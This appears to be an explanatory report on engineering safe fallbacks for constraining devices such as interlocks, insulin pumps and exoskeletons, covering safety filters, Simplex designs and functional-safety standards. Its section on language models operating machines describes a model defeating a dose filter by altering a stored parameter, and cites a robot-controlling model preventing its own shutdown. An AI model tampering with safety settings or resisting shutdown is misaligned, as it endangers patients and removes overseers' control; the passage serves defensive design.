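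Electric cars brought the problem back because some have electrically powered latches that can stop working when the low-voltage battery fails, and mechanical releases that passengers may not find in an emergency. In September 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Model Y after parents reported that they couldn't open the doors to reach children inside. In early 2026, China adopted a rule requiring mechanical releases on the inside and outside of car doors from January 2027, with extra time for models already approved. The rule does little to weaken security, since car doors don't need to keep adult passengers in.

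The Qiui Cellmate, a chastity lock that its wearer or a partner controlled through an app, had no such release. In 2020, the security firm Pen Test Partners reported that a flaw in the lock's remote interface could let a stranger lock every user in. The wearers had chosen the restriction, but freeing them could then require using a heavy cutting tool next to the skin.

### Choosing a way out

Any release must preserve enough of the restriction to protect other people. Mothers Against Drunk Driving's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) indicates how often interlocks stop people from driving drunk, though the group campaigns for interlock laws. A blocked attempt is also not the same as a prevented crash, since one driver may try several times in an evening. Even so, an interlock that drivers could bypass at will would lose much of its value.

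A grace period after a missed calibration costs public safety little, because the breath test still works. Dräger gives drivers seven days and LifeSafer three to ten. If everyone normally came in on time, the share of drivers locked out would be

(length of outage − grace period) ÷ calibration interval,

or zero if the grace period is longer. For an eight-day outage and a 30-day interval, seven days of grace reduces the share from 27% to about 3%. But drivers who treat the end of the grace period as the real deadline get no protection. It would be better to hold back another 10 days for confirmed outages. The calibration would then have to last 47 days, so states would need devices that had passed NHTSA's 60-day test, not just the 37-day minimum.

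A grace period is riskier with an ankle monitor. If a court has ordered the wearer to stay away from a former partner, a day without a signal could be long enough for an attack. The monitoring agency could wait a few minutes for the signal to return, then call the wearer and warn the former partner, without treating the lost signal as proof of a breach.

Devices can also make more decisions locally. An ankle monitor could store its wearer's curfew and locations and upload them after an outage. This would preserve evidence for an innocent wearer but would not give a victim a live warning. Local decisions give the wearer more to tamper with, since the wearer has physical access to both the clock and the sensor. The monitor should therefore sign its records so that officials can detect later changes.

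A person on call can consider circumstances that the designer didn't foresee. According to Intoxalock's *What's the Actual Cost of an Ignition Interlock Lockout*, some locked-out drivers can get an emergency code that temporarily lets them drive. Emergency codes work better for one driver with a sick child than for an outage in which thousands call at once. Callers can lie about emergencies, so the company should record each code and limit how often a driver can get one.

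The last option is a manual release that anyone can use but that shows when it has been used, like a seal that breaks. In 2010, NHTSA considered a version for interlocks that would allow a single start without a breath test. The device would record the start, and the override would not work if the interlock malfunctioned. Consumer Safety Technology, the company behind Intoxalock, objected that this gave a drunk driver "one free pass". LifeSafer argued that a driver should have an override precisely when the interlock malfunctions. NHTSA dropped the proposal in 2013 and left the decision to the states.

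Both companies had a point, but a narrower release would have been possible in the 2026 outage. The breath sensors were working, so a release could have ignored the overdue calibration and still required a clean breath test. A driver whose sensor had failed would need an override that skips the breath test, which is riskier because a drunk driver could use it and crash before anyone read the record.

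An ankle monitor strap that staff can cut already works as a tamper-evident release, but evidence of removal protects the public only if someone acts on it. Fox 26 Houston's *Harris County electronic monitoring program doesn't track defendants who become fugitives* describes a program in which officials would report a Friday removal the following Monday. In Chicago, 246 of 3,048 monitored defendants were missing in May 2026, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Nearly 1 in 12 defendants on ankle monitors in Chicago* (2026). A stronger strap might have stopped some of them, but it would also slow hospital staff who needed to remove it. Responding faster to removals would protect the public without making the strap harder to remove.

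A lock on the body or on a room needs a manual release that works without power, a phone or a network. If the person it restrains mustn't have access to the release, someone close enough to use it in time must have access. Some people will escape as a result, but that is less serious than a death in a locked room, because police can find an escaped person and a death is irreversible.

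## Keeping a learned controller within safe limits

A learned controller produces a command for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. If a sensor drops out, or the wearer of an exoskeleton starts climbing a ladder, the network still calculates a torque and the motors apply it. Nothing in the command shows that it may be unreliable. Designers therefore add a safety filter, a simple, separately checked layer that blocks or alters any command that would take the device outside safe limits.

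Training a controller to respect safety rules doesn't remove this need. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight methods that train a controller by trial and error and penalize dangerous outcomes. Each controller learned to recommend insulin doses and meals for one simulated patient, and the researchers then tested it on nine others. With seven of the methods, time in the target glucose range fell from 83–89% for the training patients to 74–78% for the new ones. With the eighth, it was below 40% for both. Training on hundreds of patients would probably make the drop smaller, but the next patient could still differ from all of them.

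### A guard that does not depend on the controller

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a guard that checks each command the controller proposes. It passes on safe commands unchanged, and replaces unsafe ones or alters them as little as possible. The guard needs only the state of the system and the proposed command, so engineers can verify it once and keep it when they retrain the network. It is also simpler to verify because it has no performance goals to meet. Hobbs and colleagues still expect engineers to have some confidence in the controller itself.

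The controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A guard has to act before anything breaks a limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, the states that break no rule at present, from the safe set, the states from which the system can go on obeying the rules. For a car at distance d from the wall, with a maximum deceleration of a, the highest safe speed is

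√(2 × a × d).

The same formula applies to an exoskeleton joint nearing the end of its range. If the motor can slow the joint by 1,000° per second every second, the joint can safely turn at up to 200° per second with 20° left, but only about 141° per second with 10° left.

Insulin has a similar problem. Suppose a wearer's glucose is 110 mg/dL, each unit of insulin lowers it by 50, and 1.5 units are still active in her body. Her glucose is normal now, but it is heading for 35 mg/dL even if the pump stops immediately.

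### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture, a long-established safeguard, combines an unverified advanced controller, a simpler verified backup controller, and a decision module that switches between them. The advanced controller runs the device as long as the backup could still take over safely.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the backup can take over in that state and keep the system safe. The decision module must switch to the backup before the system leaves the recoverable states. A common method is to set the switching threshold inside their boundary by a margin equal to the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. If glucose can fall by at most 4 mg/dL a minute and the module checks every five minutes, the margin is 20 mg/dL.

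A more capable backup allows the advanced controller more freedom. In an insulin pump, the backup might only be able to suspend delivery. A state is then recoverable only if the insulin already active will not take glucose too low. A pump that could also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, would have more recoverable states, so the advanced controller could dose more freely.

Designers must also decide when the advanced controller gets control back. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the state is safe again, so a device near the safety boundary may switch back and forth. In an exoskeleton, that could turn the torque on and off while the wearer takes a single step. A latched design keeps the backup controller in charge until a release condition holds, such as the wearer standing still.

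Verifying a backup in advance can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation, so even the backup can be a neural network. These checks take computing time that a small device may not have. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes variants that use a stored safe sequence of commands if a check does not finish in time. The paper favors Simplex where computing power is limited, but notes that the switching rule can be no better than the designer's map of the recoverable region.

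According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller, and the system stays safe only if the backup and the decision module run correctly. If all three share one processor, a crash can stop the backup along with the advanced controller.

A switch without a verified backup gives much weaker protection. In *Learning a Control Policy for Fall Prevention on an Assistive Walking Device*, Kumar, Ha and colleagues (2019) trained one program to predict a fall 40 milliseconds ahead and another to control the hip motors until the user regained balance. In simulation, this enlarged the range of pushes that the user could withstand by 35%. The predictor was more than 94% accurate, but the researchers tested it on randomly disturbed states, so the figure doesn't measure how often it would raise a false alarm in ordinary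 walking. Neither program was formally verified, so although the results are evidence that the device would help on average, they don't rule out that it would sometimes make a fall worse.

### The control barrier condition

Simplex replaces the whole command, whereas a control barrier filter changes it only as much as necessary. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the system's state x that is zero at the edge of the safe set, positive inside it and negative outside. The filter then allows only commands for which

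rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. As h shrinks, so does the rate at which it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts inside the safe set therefore stays inside it. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) combines this condition with a filter that selects the allowed command closest to the one the controller requested.

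For an exoskeleton joint, h could be the number of degrees left before the end of its range. With α set at 5 per second, the joint may approach the end at up to 100° per second when it has 20° left, but at only up to 10° per second when it has 2° left. A larger α would let it move faster near the end but leave less room for error.

That version assumes the motor can change the joint's speed instantly. A real leg takes time to slow down, so h must also include speed. One suitable choice is 2 × a × d − speed², which is positive only while the joint can still stop in time.

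The filter enforces only its limits. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) warns that adding a filter can destabilize a controller that was stable without it, and can create new points at which the system comes to rest. For example, an exoskeleton leg might stop halfway through a step because every command that would finish the step breaks a limit. The wearer could then fall even though the joint is within its range.

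### Filtering an insulin dose

A simplified filter for an insulin pump needs only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the wearer's glucose is 150 mg/dL, 0.8 units of insulin are still active, each unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the designer has set a floor of 80. These figures are illustrative. The active insulin will bring her glucose down to

150 − (0.8 × 50) = 110 mg/dL.

That leaves 30 mg/dL above the floor, so the most insulin the pump may add is

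30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 units.

If the learned controller requests 2 units of insulin, the filter cuts the dose to 0.6 units, because the full dose would lower the patient's glucose to 10 mg/dL, which could kill her. The filter leaves a request for 0.4 units unchanged.

This is a barrier filter in discrete steps, where h is the 30 mg/dL margin above the floor and each unit of insulin reduces h by 50 mg/dL. A more cautious designer could limit each dose to using half the remaining margin, which would cap this dose at 0.3 units and have the same effect as choosing a smaller α.

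### When the reading or the patient model is wrong

The filter's calculation is only as accurate as the numbers it uses. The table shows the wearer's final glucose level after the permitted 0.6 units if one of those numbers were wrong.

| Error | Figure the filter uses | True figure | Eventual glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 80 mg/dL |
| The sensor reads too high | 150 mg/dL | 120 mg/dL | 50 mg/dL |
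| Insulin acts more strongly than usual | 50 mg/dL per unit | 70 mg/dL per unit | 52 mg/dL |
| She injected a unit that the pump has no record of | 0.8 units active | 1.8 units active | 30 mg/dL |
| She has eaten, and the food will raise her glucose by 100 mg/dL | No rise | 100 mg/dL rise | 180 mg/dL |

The filter approves a dangerous dose in the first three error cases. The sensor error is especially hard to catch if the controller and the filter use the same sensor, because one false reading then affects both the dose and the check.

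In the last case, the filter blocks a good dose. If the controller had accounted for the meal, its 2 units would have brought her to 110 mg/dL, while the filter leaves her at 180. A filter with less information than the controller will sometimes wrongly overrule it, and people who see this happen often may want to turn the filter off.

A designer can allow for errors by calculating with pessimistic values. If the sensor might read 15 mg/dL too high and a unit might lower glucose by as much as 60 mg/dL, the largest dose becomes

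(150 − 15 − 0.8 × 60 − 80) ÷ 60 ≈ 0.12 units.

This is a fifth of the earlier limit, so the wearer would spend more time with high glucose. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) proposes a provably safe insulin controller for patients whose exact parameters are uncertain. Such a proof holds only for the assumed range of uncertainty. If that range included only the patient's sensitivity to insulin, the proof would not cover the unrecorded injection in the table.

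### A filter that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues also tested a more sophisticated filter, which they call a predictive shield. A neural network forecasts the patient's glucose for each of the doses the controller ranks highest, using recent data to adjust its forecasts to the individual. The shield makes the controller less likely to choose a dose if the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises too high.

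The floor of 80 leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL above 70, the usual threshold for low glucose. The researchers proved that if the probability of a forecast overestimating glucose by more than this margin is at most α (here a failure probability, not the barrier constant), a dose that the shield permits keeps glucose at 70 or above with a probability of at least 1 − α. The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so with a decision every five minutes and an α of 1%, the condition would allow an average of nearly three such overestimates a day.

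The proof also describes a stricter shield than the one tested. The tested shield lowers the probability of a risky dose without reducing it to zero. When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule blocks all insulin and gives carbohydrate. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the shield stops checking forecasts because small errors in that range had made it recommend sugar too often. The patient then relies on the learned controller when a mistake would be especially dangerous.

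Even so, the shield helped most of the controllers. Among simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, time in range rose by 3 to 8 percentage points for six of the eight training methods and fell very slightly for the other two. The average gain across all eight was 4.5 points, but the paper gives 6.08, which is close to the average for the six that improved. Time in range rose by up to 14 points for patients with type 2 diabetes who used pumps. It also rose for those without pumps, but their glucose became more variable with three of the methods.

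The shield could not make a bad controller perform well. The one that had performed worst still kept patients with type 1 diabetes in range only 35% of the time, because the shield mostly chooses among doses that the controller already rates highly. A simpler guard with fixed rules sometimes did better with bad controllers, but it often made control worse when the controller was good. It corrected high glucose so aggressively that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which raised it again.

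All these results come from a simulator. The forecasting network had an average error of 2.8 mg/dL over two hours, but it learned from data produced by the same simulator that tested it. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could invalidate the forecasts. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) describes another learned insulin controller that checks every dose using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the safety margin from the size of past forecasting errors. The method works only while future errors resemble past ones, and they can differ when the controller is used on a new patient or an existing patient becomes ill.

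### An exoskeleton that switches off in unfamiliar movement

Another kind of guard checks whether the current situation resembles the training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*, Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues (2025) built one for motorized boots that help the wearer push off the ground. The boots' controller learned from nine people walking and jogging on a treadmill. Help at the wrong moment, such as when the foot is in the air, could trip the wearer.

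The guard consists of seven neural networks, each trained to estimate how far through a stride each leg is. Networks trained on the same movements tend to agree when they receive similar data and to diverge when the data are unfamiliar. The guard measures their disagreement as

score = (variance of the seven left-leg estimates + variance of the seven right-leg estimates) ÷ 2.

When the score exceeds a threshold, the motors let out their cables and the boots stop helping. The researchers set the threshold so that 99.5% of the training data fell below it. This required no examples of unfamiliar movement, which is useful because nobody could record every movement a person might make.

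Three new users then wore the boots around a university campus. They climbed stairs and ramps, picked up objects, sat down, jumped off a curb, exercised, walked and jogged. Three observers from outside the research team watched videos of them and marked when each person was walking or jogging, which counted as familiar movement. Everything else, including stairs, counted as unfamiliar.

The guard achieved an F1 score of 89.3%. F1 combines two measures. Precision was 88.6%, meaning that 88.6% of the time the guard allowed assistance, the movement was familiar. Recall was 90.1%, meaning that the guard allowed assistance during 90.1% of familiar movement. F1 is their harmonic mean:

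F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 88.6 × 90.1 ÷ (88.6 + 90.1) ≈ 89.3.

The paper's text instead defines recall in terms of unfamiliar movement. But its tables fit the definition used here better, because leaving out the stairs raises precision without changing recall.

The guard correctly switched off assistance during about 84% of unfamiliar movement and wrongly allowed it during the other 16%. Without the stairs, the share wrongly allowed falls to about 9%. F1 does not show these shares directly, but they can be calculated from the paper's Youden's J statistic, which was 74.4%. J is recall plus the share of unfamiliar movement correctly identified, minus 100%.

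The guard was much less reliable in some situations than in others.

| Situation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Walking up and down ramps | 96.7% |
| Slow unfamiliar movements | 90.7% |
| Walking on level ground | 89.4% |
| Fast unfamiliar movements | 86.7% |
| Jogging | 86.5% |
| Stairs on the outdoor course | 71.1% |
| Within half a second of a change between familiar and unfamiliar movement | 65.5% |

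The networks probably agreed on the outdoor stairs because the steps were unusually shallow, so climbing them resembled walking up a ramp. On a steeper, standard staircase, accuracy was 88.9%. Agreement therefore shows only that the networks produce similar outputs, and they can all be wrong. Tourk and colleagues argue that mistakes on movements close to walking are less dangerous because the assistance may still be useful. This is plausible for a shallow step, but they did not measure it.

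Changes of movement are harder to classify because each decision uses the previous second of data, and smoothing the score adds about a quarter of a second of delay. Someone who stops walking and jumps may therefore get assistance meant for walking. F1 near these changes was only 55.8%. The researchers suggest changing the torque gradually, which would make the effect of a late decision less abrupt.

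Performance was also worse outside the laboratory. In an earlier test on recorded movements, J had been 92.3%, compared with 58.5–70.9% for the three alternative designs. The threshold should have interrupted assistance during about 0.5% of familiar movement, but outdoors it did so during about 10%. New users, new ground and the motors' effect on the wearer's gait could all have contributed.

Three users are enough to show that the system can run outdoors in real time but too few to show that it is safe. Even if none of them had stumbled, the result would be compatible with a problem that affects up to 63% of users (the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3)). All three could also jog and jump, so the test reveals little about people with a weak leg or an irregular gait. These people's ordinary walking might differ from the networks' training data, and they might therefore lose assistance when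 they most need it.

Switching off is a reasonable response for these boots because the wearer can walk without them. In an exoskeleton that supports a paralyzed person, the same disagreement score could instead trigger a controlled descent into a chair.

### Industrial guidance on failing safely

Voluntary guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 addresses similar problems in factories and other plants. In the section on failsafe mechanisms, the agencies advise operators to ensure that an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations. They warn that adding AI to an existing plant inevitably creates new ways for it to fail. Operators should therefore cover these failures in their safety and incident procedures, include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI, and plan for attacks on it as well as accidental failures.

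The guidance also states that every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that operators should set thresholds in advance for when that happens. If a neural network controls the fuel flow to a boiler, for example, the plant could return to its old PID controller whenever the measured pressure differs from the network's forecast by more than a set amount. This is close to Simplex, with the old controller as the backup.

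When AI directly controls equipment, a problem can escalate before staff notice it, so the agencies recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, and points at which a person must intervene. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity so that investigators can distinguish them from those of staff or other machines. Operators should also negotiate control over when AI features are on, and ask whether a product can run without a constant connection to the vendor.

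This advice is sensible but leaves the hardest engineering to the operator. It includes no numerical thresholds and no method for proving that a backup can take over in time. It is also meant for organizations with trained staff, whom the agencies want to keep practicing manual operation. A person wearing a pump at home has no such staff, so her device has to switch to the backup itself.

### Language models that operate machines

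A language model can operate a machine by calling software tools, writing code or changing settings. CISA and its partners note that developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different outputs. One safe response in a test is therefore weak evidence that the next response will be safe.

A safety filter can limit a language model as well as any other controller. If the model requests 2 units of insulin in the earlier example, the filter still cuts the dose to 0.6. But this works only if every command has to pass through the filter and the model cannot alter it. A model with access to the pump's settings could defeat the filter without touching its code. If it changed the recorded effect of insulin from 50 mg/dL per unit to 10, the filter would calculate a maximum dose of

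(150 − 0.8 × 10 − 80) ÷ 10 = 6.2 units.

The request for 2 units would then pass, and the wearer's glucose would still fall toward 10 mg/dL. The model might make this change by mistake, for instance while updating a setting it had classified as out of date.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials. One proposed explanation for such results is ambiguous instructions.

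A designer can decide where to put the stop without first settling why a model might disable it. A model with access to the stop could disable it because it misunderstands an instruction, puts its task ahead of the instruction, or follows a command that an attacker has hidden in its input. Better training and clearer instructions may make these failures rarer, but a stop that depends on the model behaving correctly can fail at the same time as the model. If the model cannot alter the stop, the stop can still work when the model's behavior is wrong.

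Besides the stop button, the protected part has to include the filter's code, its limits, the patient values it uses, the readings it receives and the clock that triggers a timeout, so that the model cannot change them. A separate processor can hold these and accept changes only with credentials that the model never receives. The model may request a stop where stopping is harmless, but it should not be able to cancel or delay one. For a machine that is safe without power, an emergency button that directly cuts the supply to the motors, like Levio's, meets this requirement without software.

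Separating the safety settings from the learned controller makes some repairs slower. A clinician has to use the protected route to correct a patient's insulin sensitivity setting, and a manufacturer cannot let the model fix a faulty limit. The delay is reasonable because a wrong setting could permit a fatal dose.

If a device must keep working, its backup mode needs the same protection as the stop mechanism. For example, a pacemaker with a learned controller would need a fixed pacing program that the controller cannot edit, and enough reserved battery power to run it.

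## Showing that a disable function will work when needed

Even if no controller can alter a stop, it can fail because a wire breaks, a contact welds shut or a programmer made a mistake. Engineers cannot rule out such failures, so they estimate their frequency and decide whether it is low enough.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for industrial equipment. It treats the whole path from the button to the motor as one safety function and assigns that function a safety integrity level (SIL), which is a range of tolerated rates of dangerous failure. A failure counts as dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when needed. Machine builders often use the performance levels (PL) of ISO 13849 instead, which cover much the same range.

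| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | No level | PL a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | No level |

A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means an average of one dangerous failure in ten million hours of use. For functions needed no more than once a year, IEC 61508 has a separate scale based on the probability that the function fails when needed. The risk assessment determines the required level, which rises with the likelihood and severity of injury.

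The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from April 2010 (IEC, 2010). IEC (2026) lists the third edition of Part 1 as still in development, with voting closing on November 13, 2026. The latest edition of ISO 13849-1 is from 2023, and *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on continuous compliance, cites it. IEC 62061, which applies safety integrity levels (SILs) to machinery, reached edition 2.2 in March 2026, according to IEC.

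### From component rates to failures per year

Suppose a disable function consists of a button, a logic unit that reads it, and a contactor that cuts power to the motors. The rates below are invented.

| Part | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Button | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Logic unit | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Contactor | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Whole function | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The rates add up because the stop fails if any one of the parts fails. The total is in the SIL 2 band. The contactor contributes 71% of it, so a contactor that failed half as often would lower the total to 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, while a perfect button would lower it only to 4.0 × 10⁻⁷. If 10,000 people each use such a device for 2,000 hours a year, the expected number of dangerous failures is

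10,000 × 2,000 × 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ = 8.4 per year.

After any of these failures, the device's stop button doesn't work, but someone gets hurt only if they need the button before anybody finds the fault.

The achievable level depends on the hardware's design as well as its failure rate. Under ISO 13849, a single channel with no automatic testing can reach PL c at most, even though 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ falls in the band for PL d. IEC 61508 also limits the SIL based on how many faults the hardware can tolerate and the share of dangerous faults it detects. These limits are sensible because component failure rates are estimates, and a single channel has no backup if the estimates are too low.

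### Adding a second channel

A designer could add a second button circuit, logic unit and contactor, so that either channel can cut the power. The two channels would almost never be out of action together if they failed independently, but some causes can make both fail at once. For example, a short circuit can weld two contactors in the same box, and water can get into both circuits. Engineers call these common-cause failures and estimate what share of each channel's dangerous failures they account for.

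If that share is 5%, the rate at which one event disables both channels is

0.05 × 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The fleet would then have about 0.42 dangerous failures a year, or one every 2.4 years, instead of 8.4. The two channels could also fail separately, one after the other, before anyone finds the first fault. With a full test every 2,000 hours, that adds approximately

(0.95 × 4.2 × 10⁻⁷)² × 2,000 ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

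which is less than 2% of the common-cause figure. A third channel of the same design would therefore achieve little. It would be better to use contactors of different makes, put them in separate enclosures and route their cables separately. The 5% matters more than any other number in the calculation, yet designers usually get it from a scoring checklist and not from failure data. If the true share is 10%, the yearly count doubles to 0.84. IEC has added requirements on common-cause failures to the third edition of the hardware part of IEC 61508.

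A second channel also makes unwanted stops more frequent, because either channel can trigger one. If each channel cuts the power by mistake once in a million hours, the fleet's unwanted stops rise from 20 to 40 a year. If the device holds up a paralyzed person, each of those 20 extra stops is a possible fall. The designer of such a device has to treat supporting the user as another safety function, with its own tolerated failure rate.

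### How often to test

A stop button can be broken for months without anyone noticing, because people rarely press it. Testing does not make the parts more reliable, but it shortens the time a fault stays hidden. For a single channel with failure rate λ and a complete test every T hours, the average probability that the stop is out of action is about

λ × T ÷ 2.

Suppose each of the 10,000 users needs the button once a year. With a test every 2,000 hours, or once a year, the probability that the button fails when pressed is 0.00042, so about 4.2 people a year would press a button that does nothing. With a test at the start of every eight-hour day, the expected number falls to about 0.017 a year, or one person every 60 years.

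That improvement depends on the test finding every fault. Pressing the button while the motors are idle confirms that the contactor opens, but not that it can open while carrying full current. If the daily test misses 10% of dangerous faults, those stay hidden until someone replaces the device. Over a ten-year life of 20,000 hours, the average probability from the missed faults alone is

0.1 × 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ × 20,000 ÷ 2 = 0.00042.

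The daily test would then be no better on average than a complete annual test. A sensible schedule combines a quick daily check with an occasional test under realistic load.

Some devices can't be tested realistically. Nobody should stop an implanted heart pump every morning to check that it stops, because it may not restart. An exoskeleton user can do the daily check while seated.

### Failures that the rates leave out

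Component rates describe random hardware faults, such as a spring that breaks or a chip that burns out. Software does not wear out, but a bug is in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. Suppose the logic unit counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after 49.7 days, and the program then stops reading the button. Every device that stays on for 50 days would lose its stop function. In a two-channel device, both channels would fail together if they ran the same program and started at the same time, so the common-cause share for that fault would be 100% rather than 5%.

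IEC 61508 therefore handles design errors through the development process. It recommends stricter methods of specifying, reviewing and testing software at higher levels, and rates the result as a "systematic capability". According to IEC, the third edition clarifies how this capability differs from the SIL that a function requires, and its software part adds requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change). Careful development makes bugs less likely, but it doesn't produce a number to add to 4.2 × 10⁻⁷. A claim of "SIL 2" therefore rests on a calculated rate for the hardware and a judgment about how well people developed the software.

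The calculation also leaves out attacks. An intruder who can reprogram both logic units can defeat both channels, regardless of their failure rates. According to IEC's description, the third edition's security requirements cover only the hazard and risk analysis, and it refers to separate standards for the rest.

### How medical standards differ

Medical device makers start from ISO 14971:2019, which has no equivalent of the SIL table. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and estimates the risk from each hazard. It then reduces that risk, preferably by changing the design, then by adding protection, and only then by warning the user. A fallback mode under IEC 60601-1-10 would be one form of protection. If the remaining risk is above the manufacturer's limit and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit.

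Suppose an automated insulin system prevents 60 cases of severe low glucose a year among 10,000 wearers, but causes five by failing to suspend insulin when it should. (These figures are invented.) The system does more good than harm, but the manufacturer should still add a second sensor if it could prevent three of those five cases at reasonable cost. The people harmed may also be different from the people helped, which a simple total doesn't show.

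This approach suits devices that are dangerous to stop, because one analysis covers both the harm from failing to stop and the harm from stopping by mistake. Its weakness is that each manufacturer sets its own criteria, so two manufacturers can reach different answers about the same device, whereas a SIL target at least gives outsiders a number to check.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, bases the developer's duties on the severity of possible harm. Software is in class A if it cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk of harm, in class B if the harm could be a non-serious injury, and in class C if it could be death or serious injury. Class C carries the most duties, including a detailed design for every software unit. When choosing the class, developers must assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1. An accompanying explanation says that this assumption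 applies only to choosing the class, but manufacturers tend to overlook it, according to the Johner Institute, a consulting firm for medical device makers.

Assuming that software will fail removes the need to invent a failure rate for it, and gives manufacturers a financial reason to add independent protection. If a program that suspends insulin could kill the wearer by failing, it belongs in class C. It may qualify for a lower class if a separate hardware limit would keep the overdose below a dangerous amount. The safety argument then depends on the hardware limit, so the manufacturer has to show that the limit works.

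The current text of IEC 62304 is the 2006 edition with a 2015 amendment. Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the committee had worked through almost 1,500 comments on a 2025 draft and was preparing a second one. The institute expects no final draft before 2028 and thinks publication may be delayed until 2029, though IEC forecasts October 2028.

### Why learned components fit badly

Suppose a manufacturer adds a neural network to detect the user shouting "stop". Nobody can write a complete specification for it, because nobody can list every voice, accent and background noise in which it must work. A tester therefore cannot show that the network meets all its requirements. Some of those requirements are set by the training data, so conditions missing from the data are missing from the requirements too.

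The network also has no accepted failure rate. If it recognized 99.9% of shouts in a test, its failure rate of one in 1,000 would seem respectable on the scale IEC 61508 uses for rarely needed functions, but would apply only to shouts like those in the test. A frightened user who is being pinned may scream or gasp, and the network may fail every time. A speech recognizer might therefore fail most often when people need the stop, whereas contactors don't usually become less reliable because the user is in trouble.

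Field use supplies the missing evidence slowly. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than one real emergency in 1,000, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 emergencies without a miss. Millions of hours in which nobody shouts are no evidence that the network would respond to a shout. If the manufacturer retrains the network on new data, its behavior changes, and the count should start again unless the manufacturer can show that the old evidence still applies. IEC 61508 allows developers to reuse software that is "proven in use", but a safety engineer calls the requirements for this weak in the mailing-list post *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*.

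Carmakers have had to extend their standards to cover this kind of failure. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers design faults and random hardware faults, while ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where a function performs badly although no part is faulty. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in road vehicles. Its scope, published by the British standards body BSI, lists "output insufficiencies" alongside design faults and random hardware faults. The ankle exoskeleton guard's mistakes on shallow stairs were output insufficiencies, because its sensors and processor were working.

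*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes meeting the highest integrity levels for cars as a major hurdle for AI. It proposes a separate monitor, a form of safety filter, that keeps the AI's output within specified limits.

### TR 5469 and the TS 22440 series

The main international guidance on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes three uses of AI, which lead to different safety arguments:

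| Use | Example in a constraining device |
|---|---|
| AI inside a safety function | A network that recognizes a call for help and stops the motors |
| A conventional safety function that guards equipment under AI control | A fixed dose cap on a learned insulin controller |
| AI as a tool for developing a safety function | A language model that writes code for the dose cap |

A conventional guard is the easiest to defend because existing standards apply to it, while AI inside the safety function is the hardest. The risk of using an AI tool to write code is easy to underestimate, since a mistake in that code can end up in every device even though the finished product contains no AI.

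TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They aren't sufficient for Class II, but developers can identify the properties that matter and suitable methods for achieving them. For Class III, developers can't identify such properties and methods. To find where problems arise, the report divides an AI system's work into acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and producing outputs. A speech recognizer could fail at any of these stages, for example because the recordings included no screams, because it learned to rely on the microphone's hum, or because the processor responded too late.

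The document is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC (2024) published it on January 8, 2024, and it is still current. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted it without changes that June.

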